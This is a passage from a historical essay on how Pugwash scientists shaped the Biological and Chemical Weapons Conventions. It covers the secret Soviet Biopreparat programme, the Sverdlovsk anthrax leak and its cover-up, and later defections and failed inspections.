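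Some participants had first-hand knowledge of the weapons. Theodor Rosebury had worked in the American wartime biological programme. Mikhail Dubinin, a chemist and member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had a long connection to Soviet preparations for chemical warfare. His paper included data on nerve agents that were still secret in the West, and the US Army did not publish its own estimates for about another twenty years. Perry Robinson calls the disclosure remarkable, but a Soviet academician with Dubinin's background is unlikely to have released such data abroad without permission.

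The participants unanimously adopted a statement recommending that all countries renounce the use of chemical and biological weapons by joining the Geneva Protocol. Countries that had reserved a right to retaliate in kind should give it up. The participants also wanted governments to end official secrecy in microbiology, toxicology and related research, because it made other countries suspect the worst. A scientific committee under the United Nations could help end this secrecy and also investigate charges like those made in Korea.

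The statement did not propose inspections. The participants thought inspecting for biological and chemical weapons would be "incomparably more difficult" than inspecting for nuclear ones, and they hoped openness would serve some of the same purpose. But openness reassures a rival only if both sides practise it, and until then it may help the rival's weapons scientists. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet programme had already learned a good deal from two books Rosebury published on the subject.

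### A forum for biologists

Pugwash did little more about biological weapons until its conference in Dubrovnik in September 1963. There, two Czechoslovak scientists, Ivan Málek and Karel Raska, presented a paper arguing that biological weapons were easier to acquire than nuclear ones, could be used by terrorists, and were extremely hard to defend against. They called for talks on a disarmament agreement. Kaplan, Málek and four other scientists continued the discussion on the beach. One of the four was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had spent that summer studying biological weapons at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

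Meselson had just visited the Paris office of the Western European Union's inspection agency. Since 1959 the union, a defence pact, had been sending small teams to laboratories in its mainland member countries to examine their production records and the direction of their research. The group on the beach proposed trying similar inspections in a few countries from Western, Eastern and non-aligned Europe. A year later, at the conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, sixteen participants held a special session on the idea and persuaded Pugwash to set up a Biological Warfare Study Group.

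The biologists had good reasons for wanting their own forum. Arms control in Pugwash was dominated by physicists, who were used to thinking about two superpowers with large, visible arsenals. In 1962 a Pugwash working group had agreed that the procedures for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological and chemical weapons, a conclusion Perry Robinson finds astonishing. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials, but microbes multiply, and many countries could grow them. Private American-Soviet talks suited nuclear questions, but for biological weapons they would have left out most of the countries that mattered. Rumours of biological weapons work in West Germany, which Perry Robinson says had some basis, strengthened the argument for involving other Europeans.

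The study group met seven times between 1964 and 1969, with 64 participants from 16 countries in all. At a meeting in Stockholm in October 1965, it began detailed planning for the trial inspections, with the Swedish microbiologist Carl-Göran Hedén as coordinator. A senior official of the Western European Union's inspection agency advised on the questionnaires that laboratories should fill in before a visit. The group also planned joint international research on quick ways to detect and identify microbes, hoping that governments would then be less inclined to do this research secretly in military laboratories.

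Pugwash could not pay for such work. In July 1966 the Swedish parliament opened and funded the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which took over the projects. By 1970 so many of the study group's members were working with SIPRI that there seemed little point in further meetings. SIPRI's six-volume study of chemical and biological warfare traces its origin to a group of concerned microbiologists in 1964. The final volume includes an account of visits to biological laboratories in several countries. About 90 people from 19 countries took part in the project or its meetings. From late 1968 SIPRI gave draft chapters to the delegations negotiating in Geneva, mainly to help those from smaller countries, which had few technical experts.

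The organizers could learn from the trial inspections which records were useful and how much access a laboratory would tolerate, but not whether inspectors would catch a government hiding a weapons programme, because the laboratories had agreed to the visits. The original plan covered only a few Central European countries, so it left out the superpowers' laboratories. Soviet scientists also had little part in running the work. Dubinin had served on the steering committee of the 1959 conference, but the study group's steering committee had no Soviet member until the organic chemist Oleg Reutov joined in 1974, two years after the BWC opened for signature.

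### Separating biological from chemical weapons

Members of the study group disagreed about whether to pursue a ban on biological weapons alone. In October 1965 the group decided to leave chemical weapons aside, because armies already relied on them too heavily for a treaty to be likely soon. Biological weapons were less developed and could still be stopped. Six months earlier, however, a Pugwash working group that included several of the same people had argued against separating the two. It held that chemical and biological agents form a continuous range from the temporarily disabling to the highly lethal, and that if countries stop observing the restraints on one kind, the rest may come into use too.

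The Vietnam War sharpened the disagreement. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides there, and a treaty limited to biological weapons could look like permission to continue. SIPRI took this view and publicly opposed separate treaties, so many people saw it as anti-Western. The scientists agreed about the danger but were still divided over how to address it when governments were deciding what to do.

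The British government chose to treat biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. On 1 July 1968 the disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, told Parliament that both were a priority for the Geneva talks (Hansard, 1968). Later that month he told the cabinet that progress on chemical weapons was difficult because the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol. In August Britain submitted a paper to the talks that, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA, proposed dealing with biological weapons first. CBW Events, a project that documents the history of these weapons, notes that negotiators had never before separated the two categories.

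SIPRI seems to have been less opposed to the British plan in private than in public. Perry Robinson writes that ministers in contact with the institute heard about its trial inspections and were encouraged to go ahead before Britain formally proposed the plan. The hope was that joining a biological treaty would make it harder for the United States to stay outside the Geneva Protocol. The United States ratified both in 1975. But the Foreign Office's own disarmament staff had also been looking for a next step after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments had finished negotiating earlier in 1968. Separating biological from chemical weapons was an obvious way around the American position on chemical weapons.

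Britain presented a full draft treaty on 10 July 1969. It would have banned the use, production and possession of biological weapons, as Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* records. NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that the draft included a system for making and investigating complaints.

### Meselson, Kissinger and Nixon's decision

In May 1967 the Biological Warfare Study Group met in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia. Henry Kissinger, then a professor at Harvard with Meselson, was in town for a different Pugwash meeting, on European security, and Meselson introduced him to the study group's ideas. Perry Robinson describes this as Kissinger's first exposure to serious thinking about biological arms control. Less than two years later Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser.

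The official review of American policy, however, began inside the government. The first document listed in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* is a request from the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, in the spring of 1969. Kissinger passed the proposal to Nixon. Departments then spent months preparing a joint study, and the Pentagon delivered its part late. Laird also told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together two different programmes, and he had his own reasons for wanting to treat biological research separately from chemical weapons.

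While the review was under way, the Salk Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a one-day meeting on the subject, with Meselson and the biochemist Paul Doty as co-chairmen. The 29 participants included biologists, physicists, lawyers and a few officials. In a letter to Kissinger that August, Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, reported their view that biological weapons added nothing to America's nuclear deterrent. He also reported strong interest in a suggestion by James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, that the United States might give up biological weapons on its own while keeping the right to answer a biological attack by other means.

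On 25 November 1969 Nixon did something very similar. He renounced biological weapons, ordered the stocks destroyed, limited research to defence, and announced support for the aims of the British draft. He also promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate.

The link between the meeting and the decision is fairly well documented. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff took part in the meeting, and in October he advised Kissinger on the talking points for the interdepartmental meeting on the options. On the evening of the announcement, Meselson asked Kissinger by telephone whether a paper he had written had been of any use. According to the White House record of the call, which Meselson's archive holds together with Slater's letter, Kissinger said that it had, and that it showed people inside and outside the government working together. He added that working quietly had made it hard for opponents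 to organize.

Kissinger's answer is good evidence that the scientists were useful to him, but it does not show that they changed anyone's mind. He could have valued the paper mainly as support for a choice he and Laird already favoured. The government also did not follow all the scientists' advice. Participants in the July meeting had wanted a commission and a broad public debate before any announcement, and Kissinger thought the policy succeeded partly because there was no such debate.

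Meselson probably had more influence over toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Nixon's statement left unclear whether they counted as biological or chemical weapons, and by December the press was reporting that departments disagreed. In January, Meselson (1970) urged Kissinger in *What Policy for Toxins?* to group toxins with biological weapons, arguing that the United States would lose nothing important. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February. Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes that decision to Meselson alone. This is hard to prove because other people were also arguing about it, but the circumstances fit Haas's account of expert influence well. Officials faced an unsettled technical question, and a specialist they trusted gave them a clear answer.

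Military reasons may be enough to explain the larger decision of November 1969. The United States had nuclear weapons and did not need another means of mass killing, while a cheap weapon could help poorer countries threaten it. Nixon's government also described biological weapons as unpredictable. But *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that Nixon ended the American programme just as it had succeeded technically, after 25 years of work, so technical failure cannot explain the decision. The weapons' lack of strategic value might, and the participants in the July meeting had made that argument to Kissinger. Because the scientists used the military argument themselves, their influence is difficult to separate from the appeal of the argument.

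Nixon also faced diplomatic pressure. The UN Secretary-General had published an expert report on chemical and biological weapons, the British draft was under discussion in Geneva, and the American ambassador to the United Nations warned Kissinger that his delegation would struggle without a settled policy. Nixon could relieve some of this pressure by renouncing biological weapons, without giving up tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Kissinger told Meselson that he did not expect a major decision on chemical warfare until the war was over.

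### What the treaty left out

The Soviet Union opposed a separate biological treaty until March 1971, when it presented its own version of the British draft. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts. Newspaper headlines collected in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* show that Britain refused to sponsor the new draft and tried to improve it. The international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov records that the General Assembly approved the final text on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

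The BWC covers toxins as well as microbes, but according to Leitenberg, the superpowers removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. The verification provisions were more limited than this description suggests. In Hansard (1971), the minister Joseph Godber described a complaints procedure involving the UN Secretary-General, aimed at the use of biological weapons. It might have answered charges like those made in Korea, but it did not provide for routine laboratory inspections. Godber also noted that the new draft had dropped the express ban on use, leaving that prohibition to the Geneva Protocol.

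These omissions matter because a government can present early weapons research as defensive. Under the BWC, a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect or an ally may have a veto, as the Soviet Union had in 1952. Perry Robinson writes that both superpowers found the lack of verification acceptable, apparently for different reasons. The Soviet leadership had approved a large secret expansion of its biological weapons programme by the end of 1971.

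SIPRI's work on inspection and detection had little effect on the biological weapons ban. In February 1971, when Pugwash brought 25 specialists to Geneva to discuss a monitoring system that SIPRI's project had proposed, the negotiating governments were already deciding not to seek serious verification. Governments signed a treaty that did not use the scientists' solution, as they had after the proposal for seismic "black boxes" in 1962.

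Perry Robinson still thinks Pugwash made a difference. He asks whether the BWC would have come about at all without the contacts that Meselson, Kaplan, Hedén and others had with Kissinger and Mulley. He calls his conclusions tentative and provisional. But he had taken part in the work himself since 1968, when SIPRI hired him to organize a symposium on chemical warfare, and Pugwash's confidentiality rules prevented him from saying who had argued what.

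His question can be answered more definitely for the United States than for Britain. American letters and official papers link particular scientists to particular officials in the months before the decision. The British evidence is thinner. A list of letters in the Meselson Archive shows that Meselson wrote to Solly Zuckerman, a senior British scientific adviser, in August 1969, and that Zuckerman wrote to Mulley about Meselson four days later. However, the subject was tear gas and similar agents, and Britain had already presented its draft treaty. There is even less evidence that scientists caused the Soviet change of position in 1971. Even without Pugwash, Nixon might well have given up biological weapons, though perhaps later or without including toxins.

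### Factory visits and the chemical treaty

The BWC committed its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. Pugwash revived its study group for this purpose in 1974, with Reutov on the steering committee. Over the next 18 years the group held 25 meetings, attended by 312 people from 38 countries. It concentrated on verification, particularly on how inspectors could check a commercial factory for chemical weapons production without learning its trade secrets.

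Members tested their ideas by visiting factories. They organized trial inspections in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and, after a long postponement, East Germany in 1987. Companies such as Shell and Bayer cooperated. The preparations were perhaps as useful as the visits, because managers found out what a treaty would demand of them and could say early what they would not accept. Governments later ran their own trial inspections, and the study group helped compare the results.

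The group did other technical work directly relevant to the treaty. Finnish and Dutch laboratories compared methods for finding traces of chemical weapons in dirty, diluted samples. Another project followed the world trade in an industrial chemical that Iraq had bought to make mustard gas, so that negotiators could see how different controls would work. According to Perry Robinson, this study influenced the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. By 1992, members of the national negotiating teams outnumbered the group's traditional participants at its workshops.

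The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the kind of verification that the BWC lacks. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which the convention created in The Hague, inspects both military sites and private industry. Member states must also make violations a crime under their own laws.

The scientists' long preparation probably explains only part of the difference between the two treaties. The chemical negotiators finished after the Cold War, when Moscow was much more willing to admit foreign inspectors, and after Iraq had used mustard gas in its war with Iran. Chemical weapons are also somewhat easier to inspect for, since an army needs them in large quantities, while a small stock of microbes can quickly be grown into a large one. Still, Perry Robinson's claim for Pugwash is more convincing in the chemical case than in the biological one. He argues that industry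 would probably have joined the negotiations anyway, but more slowly and with more conflict. The study group's methods appeared in the official process after the group had tried them, as one would expect if it had influence.

Members of the BWC began negotiating a verification agreement in 1995 but never concluded one, and the Pugwash group's activities lapsed more than a decade ago. Pugwash has now revived the group, which held its first meeting online on 3 October 2025 with more than 75 participants. Several of them wanted verification of the BWC to be a priority. According to Pugwash's report of the meeting, President Trump had recently proposed such verification at the United Nations, with some help from artificial intelligence, and Russian officials had expressed interest. Some participants thought this might help start work on a verification system at the treaty's review conference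 in 2027, but several worried that the proposal had little substance.

*The control of biological weapons and the work of the Pugwash Conferences* (Guthrie, 2025), presented at the same meeting, lists six problems that scientists had identified before the BWC negotiations began. They include how to tell defensive from offensive research, how to choose inspectors whom all sides consider fair, and how to handle allegations of an attack. All six remain. The UN Secretary-General now has a procedure for investigating alleged attacks, but Guthrie warns that Western governments have done the vast majority of the work on its methods and that other countries may not accept them.

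## Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that broke the ban

While Western biologists in Pugwash were working for a ban on biological weapons, Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of the Soviet Union's ablest biochemists, was urging his government to develop new ones. He had many contacts among Western scientists and understood what they were learning to do with genes. He reportedly used that knowledge to persuade the Soviet leadership, which approved a huge expansion of its weapons programme a few months before it signed the BWC in April 1972. The programme then ran in secret for about twenty years. This is probably the most awkward case for anyone who hopes that contact between scientists will restrain rival states.

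The evidence has large gaps. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that documents from the period are still classified, and that the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or was offensive. Most of what historians know comes from scientists in its civilian half, who were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many of them for their 2012 history of more than 900 pages. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of that book by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that Zilinskas and Leitenberg admitted they could not settle why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack.

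### Weapons work behind civilian institutes

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the effort was small and unproductive. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the later, expanded programme who wrote a memoir about it, claimed that the military command had considered ending the earlier effort.

By Leitenberg's count, the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities after the expansion, and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health each ran some of the facilities. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin mass production if the country expected a major war. The 15th Directorate, a small department of the General Staff, was in charge of the programme.

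The newest part was Biopreparat, an organization set up in the early 1970s that looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines but reported to the 15th Directorate. The country already had a large civilian biotechnology industry, so another group of institutes and factories attracted little attention. Kanatjan Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, was an army doctor who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief. His memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes the disguise. He was a colonel but never wore his uniform, and he carried two sets of identity papers, one showing him as a civilian employee.

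Biopreparat also deceived its own staff. It told local residents and junior employees that its institutes did ordinary civilian research, and some of the work really was civilian. It told more trusted employees that they were working on defences against biological attack, which the BWC allows. Only people with a special clearance were officially told about the weapons. At one large virus institute, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Many others must have guessed, but scientists who had only guessed the purpose of their work were badly placed to object to it or to warn a colleague abroad.

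### Ovchinnikov's bargain

Soviet biology was weak in 1970, largely because of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. From the 1930s he used doctored data to convince Stalin that his methods would double or triple crop yields. Stalin and then Khrushchev backed him, and biologists could not openly teach or practise genetics until Khrushchev fell in 1964. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes, whose fields the state valued more, hired geneticists under false pretences so that they could continue their work. One of the country's leading centres of molecular genetics grew out of its institute of atomic energy.

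Ovchinnikov, born in 1934, was too young to have suffered much from this. He trained as a chemist and published excellent work on compounds from living organisms. He also seems to have understood early that a scientist who wanted to run an institute needed the Communist Party. He joined it in 1962, and by 1970 he was a full member of the Academy of Sciences. Soon afterwards he became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's highest body.

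Nobody could rise this fast without the party's approval. The party controlled appointments through the *nomenklatura*, a list of posts that no one could fill or vacate without a party committee's permission. The historian Nikolai Krementsov described how this system worked under Stalin. The Politburo approved the president of the Academy, the Central Committee's secretariat approved institute directors and journal editors, and regional committees approved the heads of laboratories. Even the librarian of a scientific institute needed the local committee's consent. Zilinskas finds that the system had changed little under Brezhnev, although some posts no longer required party membership.

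Party control of posts also weakened the informal sanctions scientists use to enforce a norm. The party had the final say on promotion, so a biologist it favoured could largely ignore his colleagues' disapproval. He could also get a hearing from the country's leaders more easily than most Western scientists could from theirs.

Ovchinnikov apparently used his access in 1970 or early 1971 to send the Central Committee a memorandum on biological weapons. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected, Ovchinnikov called the new biotechnology vital to national defence and asked for a long-term commitment like the one the state had made to nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum and relied on what friends in the Academy told him. He was sure Ovchinnikov had first secured the backing of senior academicians, including the Academy's president,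 Mstislav Keldysh.

Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology would soon be too far behind the West to catch up, and saw that a military use was the quickest way to get money. In a well-known remark, Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing to scientists who offered it ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas does not know whether he said this. The remark is suspiciously neat, and it would suit former weapons scientists who prefer to think that the programme's real purpose was to rescue biology.

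But the bargain it describes did take place. A top-secret decree of 1971 gave priority to biotechnology for military purposes and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Wellerstein's (2012) notes on a talk by Leitenberg, records the view that biologists pushed for the weapons programme to restart Soviet genetics quickly. Some of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons, but said he wanted political power and money to hand out to his favourites. In both accounts he volunteered, which makes his case very different from that of a scientist who dares not refuse an order.

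Ovchinnikov's foreign contacts may have helped him make his case. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably first heard about genetic engineering from Western colleagues. Aleksandr Baev, another leading academician, remembered learning of it from a distance, when he was struck by a 1969 article in *Nature* and by the news that the US Congress had voted $10 million for genetics. Either way, the science reached Moscow within a year or two.

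The norm against using this knowledge for weapons probably did not spread with it, or made little difference. A scientist can learn a technique from an article and benefit immediately, but accepting the norm would have meant giving up the argument most likely to win Ovchinnikov funding. No foreign colleague could have checked whether he had accepted it. Nobody knows what he thought about the morality of the work, and he may have believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same.

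### Other reasons for the expansion

Ovchinnikov could recommend a weapons programme but not order one. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military matters and left them to the defence ministry, where the General Staff decided which weapons to acquire. Its chief advocate of biological weapons was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the programme for most of the time since 1939.

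Smirnov needed help by the late 1960s. Some defence ministry officials thought the biological programme was achieving nothing and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Ovchinnikov could tell them that genetic engineering would produce much better weapons and that the Americans would probably develop them. This argument was persuasive because the General Staff habitually wanted whatever new technology the United States had. Zilinskas credits both men with the expansion, which seems right. Smirnov was powerful and wanted to keep the army's existing programme, but he was short of new ideas until the scientists supplied them.

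If the General Staff had acted mainly from military need, it would probably have had a clear idea of how to use the weapons. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought that China was the target. Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the delivery systems could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska, which left Europe and China. But according to Wellerstein's notes from the 2012 talk, the planners were apparently not thinking of China. The General Staff may have had plans that remain secret, but the confusion would also make sense if scientists and officers had promoted the weapons mainly because they could make them.

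Soviet officials also doubted that Nixon had really given up biological weapons. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial. Former weapons scientists recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to develop them too. Some found these briefings crude. Senior intelligence officers probably knew better, but Zilinskas notes that military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities in ways that helped generals get money.

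Part of the suspicion came from assuming that the other side behaved like one's own. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college published a doctor's speculations about future biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea, and Soviet readers may well have concluded the same about Washington. American openness could therefore look like evidence of a secret programme.

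A US deception operation made matters worse. From about 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme, while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

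Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, thinks the deception mattered. His *Polyakov's Run* (2000) asks whether it backfired on American intelligence. The title refers to Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer and double agent. Garthoff also found a reference to a secret Soviet decree of August 1967, which cited a successful American programme as the reason for new Soviet preparations. He could not obtain the decree itself, and it predated the false claim that the Americans were ignoring Nixon's order.

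Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, and the Soviet officials and senior scientists he interviewed gave him no reason to think it had mattered. He adds that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the papers date from at least fifteen years after the decision and most of the scientists were too junior in 1971 to know what intelligence the General Staff was reading. But Garthoff's case depends mainly on timing, and Soviet officials had many other reasons for suspicion. The deception probably gave supporters of the programme one more argument, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

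### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The anthrax had leaked from a military laboratory that produced it for weapons, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. Foreigners needed special permission to enter the city, so nobody from abroad could investigate.

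The story reached the West through an émigré magazine, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American intelligence agencies came to favour an accident at a weapons laboratory as the cause of the outbreak. They had satellite images of roadblocks and decontamination trucks, and knew that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The CIA then asked Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, to examine the evidence.

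Meselson had sensible reasons for doubt. Much of the information was second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain", a charge that Meselson helped to discredit. If intelligence agencies were wrong about yellow rain, they could also be wrong about Sverdlovsk.

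In 1986 Meselson tried to settle the question by asking the Soviet doctors directly, through Pugwash. Martin Kaplan, by then its secretary-general, passed his request to a Soviet disarmament ambassador in July. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records what he heard in August from four physicians who had worked in the city during the outbreak. They gave him daily counts of new patients, the patients' ages, autopsy photographs, warning leaflets and an official report. They traced the disease to a single 29-ton batch of contaminated animal feed from a meat-processing plant south-east of the city. They also told him that the victims' lungs were undamaged, which was evidence against airborne infection.

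The senior physician was Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister. Zilinskas lists him as a general who had earlier been a deputy alongside Smirnov in the biological weapons defence programme. Meselson thought he was consulting medical colleagues, but Burgasov, at least, had close ties to the military biologists whose accident he was explaining away.

In April 1988 Burgasov and two colleagues repeated their account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, before more than 200 medical scientists and arms control specialists. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the account "plausible and consistent" with what was known about earlier outbreaks. He asked for more evidence, including interviews with survivors, and suggested that the Soviet Union open the military laboratory to foreign scientists if the United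 States did the same. But he thought further Soviet documents might remove any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, says in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that he and his colleagues immediately recognized the meat story as "utter nonsense". The pattern of cases pointed to a single release into the air. They nevertheless spent months confiscating and testing meat, while KGB officers took medical records from his office. Meselson could not speak to the scientists who had seen the evidence, only to those with official permission.

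After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The team examined preserved tissue from the victims, which showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that the victims had breathed in the spores, not caught the disease from meat. The team then interviewed survivors and families, plotted where each victim had been, and compared the map with wind records.

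*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which ran parallel to the wind just before the outbreak. Contaminated meat sold at scattered markets could not easily have produced this pattern.

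The study could not show whether the laboratory had been making weapons. Meselson estimated that a gram of spores or less had escaped, an amount that might have come from defensive research. American weapons experts thought the leak must have involved pounds of anthrax, and Alibek said the site had produced it on an industrial scale. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994) therefore reported only that the Soviet Union might have broken the treaty. Foreign scientists had access to the city, medical records and witnesses, but they needed testimony from insiders to establish what the laboratory was for.

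Like Joseph Needham in the Korean case, Meselson had taken foreign colleagues at their word. But his scientific standards led him to keep asking for data and to publish the findings that proved him wrong. He could correct the error only when a new government let him into the city, thirteen years after the outbreak.

### Defection, denial and failed inspections

In late October 1989 Pasechnik attended a scientific conference abroad and defected to Britain. He told British officials about a network of laboratories far larger than Western governments had suspected, and Britain shared the information with the United States.

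Papers kept by a Central Committee official show how the Soviet government reacted. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses them to trace an argument that began in January 1990, when the foreign ministry cautiously suggested exchanging some information with the Americans about biological weapons and Sverdlovsk. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had such weapons. The foreign ministry backed down within a day.

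On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a letter about the programme. Hoffman calls the letter highly selective and concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to foreigners. Gorbachev nevertheless knew that the programme was illegal. Leitenberg reports that he repeatedly denied its existence to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher, even while he was giving up large parts of the Soviet nuclear and conventional arsenal. In August his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans, "We have no biological weapons."

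British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious than before. The Soviet Union collapsed that December, and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation early in 1992. He had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and he later said the KGB had admitted to him that the military was responsible. By his account, he had believed the weapons work had stopped, when it had only moved elsewhere. If this is true, even the region's top party official was misled by the secrecy.

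Yeltsin banned the programme in April 1992, but he left in place the military officials who had run it. More defectors reported that the work was continuing. In September the United States and Britain pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, in which it promised them access to the defence ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators then demanded access to American military laboratories in return, and insisted on agreeing definitions and rules before anyone entered a Russian military site. The talks ended in 1996 without securing access to the three main military institutes.

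The civilian institutes needed money, which gave them a reason to let foreigners in. American and European aid for converting them to peaceful work gave foreign scientists and officials regular access, so they could verify that weapons work had ended. Leitenberg is satisfied that the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites that received this aid went on to do legitimate work. When Zilinskas wrote in 2016, the Russian government had returned to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, and the defence ministry's three institutes were still closed, so foreigners could not verify that weapons work had ended there.

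### What the insiders knew

Scientists in the programme gave different accounts of what they had known about the BWC. Those at the military institutes heard about the treaty from their superiors, who told them that the Americans were breaking it. Many Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda* reported that it had come into force but did not print the articles setting out what it banned. Domaradskij said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work itself was for.

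Pasechnik's account is somewhere between these positions. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) reports that the defence ministry offered him his own laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists he could find. He thought he was building a centre for basic research to compete with the West, and learned its real purpose only after it was running. He said he did not know for a long time that the work violated a treaty, and that he repeatedly tried to move some of it to civilian uses. A defector has an obvious interest in telling his story this way, but the recruitment he describes fits the layers of deception at other institutes. It would have committed people to the programme before they faced a clear choice.

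Alibek knew much more and was slower to object. He had trained as a physician and admits that for a long time he saw no contradiction between his doctor's oath and preparations for mass murder. He earned as much as a Soviet minister and had been promoted over older colleagues. He left for the United States only in 1992, after seventeen years in Biopreparat. Historians use his testimony carefully. Leitenberg and Zilinskas reject his claim that the Soviet Union was preparing to arm its largest intercontinental missiles with germs, since it never completed or tested such a system. Historians have less reason to doubt his account of his own conscience, because it makes him look bad.

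It is hard to tell how many scientists could have refused. In the 1930s the secret police arrested microbiologists and made some of them work on military projects in prison laboratories. Some chose to stay on after their release. By the 1970s a biologist who declined to join the programme probably risked his career more than his freedom, and many must have avoided it by working elsewhere. Protest from inside was much harder. A scientist who told a foreign colleague about the weapons would have revealed a state secret, and the director to whom he might complain held his post with the party's approval. Other Soviet scientists did win some openness from the military in the 1980s, but they worked on nuclear questions and had the leadership's permission.

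Pasechnik used an international scientific conference to defect. The West learned more from him than from three decades of meetings between biologists, but he had to leave the country to speak freely, and the programme continued after he left.

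## Whether scientists under authoritarian rule can commit themselves

Pasechnik had to leave the Soviet Union before he could tell foreigners what he knew. Other Soviet scientists stayed, worked openly with Americans on arms control, and helped change their government's policy. What they were free to do determined how far foreign colleagues could rely on them. Four powers matter most: to speak publicly against official policy, to refuse work, to report violations, and to change policy. A scientist may have one without the others. In the 1980s the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov could change Soviet policy but do little without permission, whereas Andrei Sakharov said publicly what he thought and spent almost seven years in exile for it.

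### The seismic agreement of 1986

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. Reagan refused to join him, citing the familiar doubts that anyone could verify a ban on underground tests.

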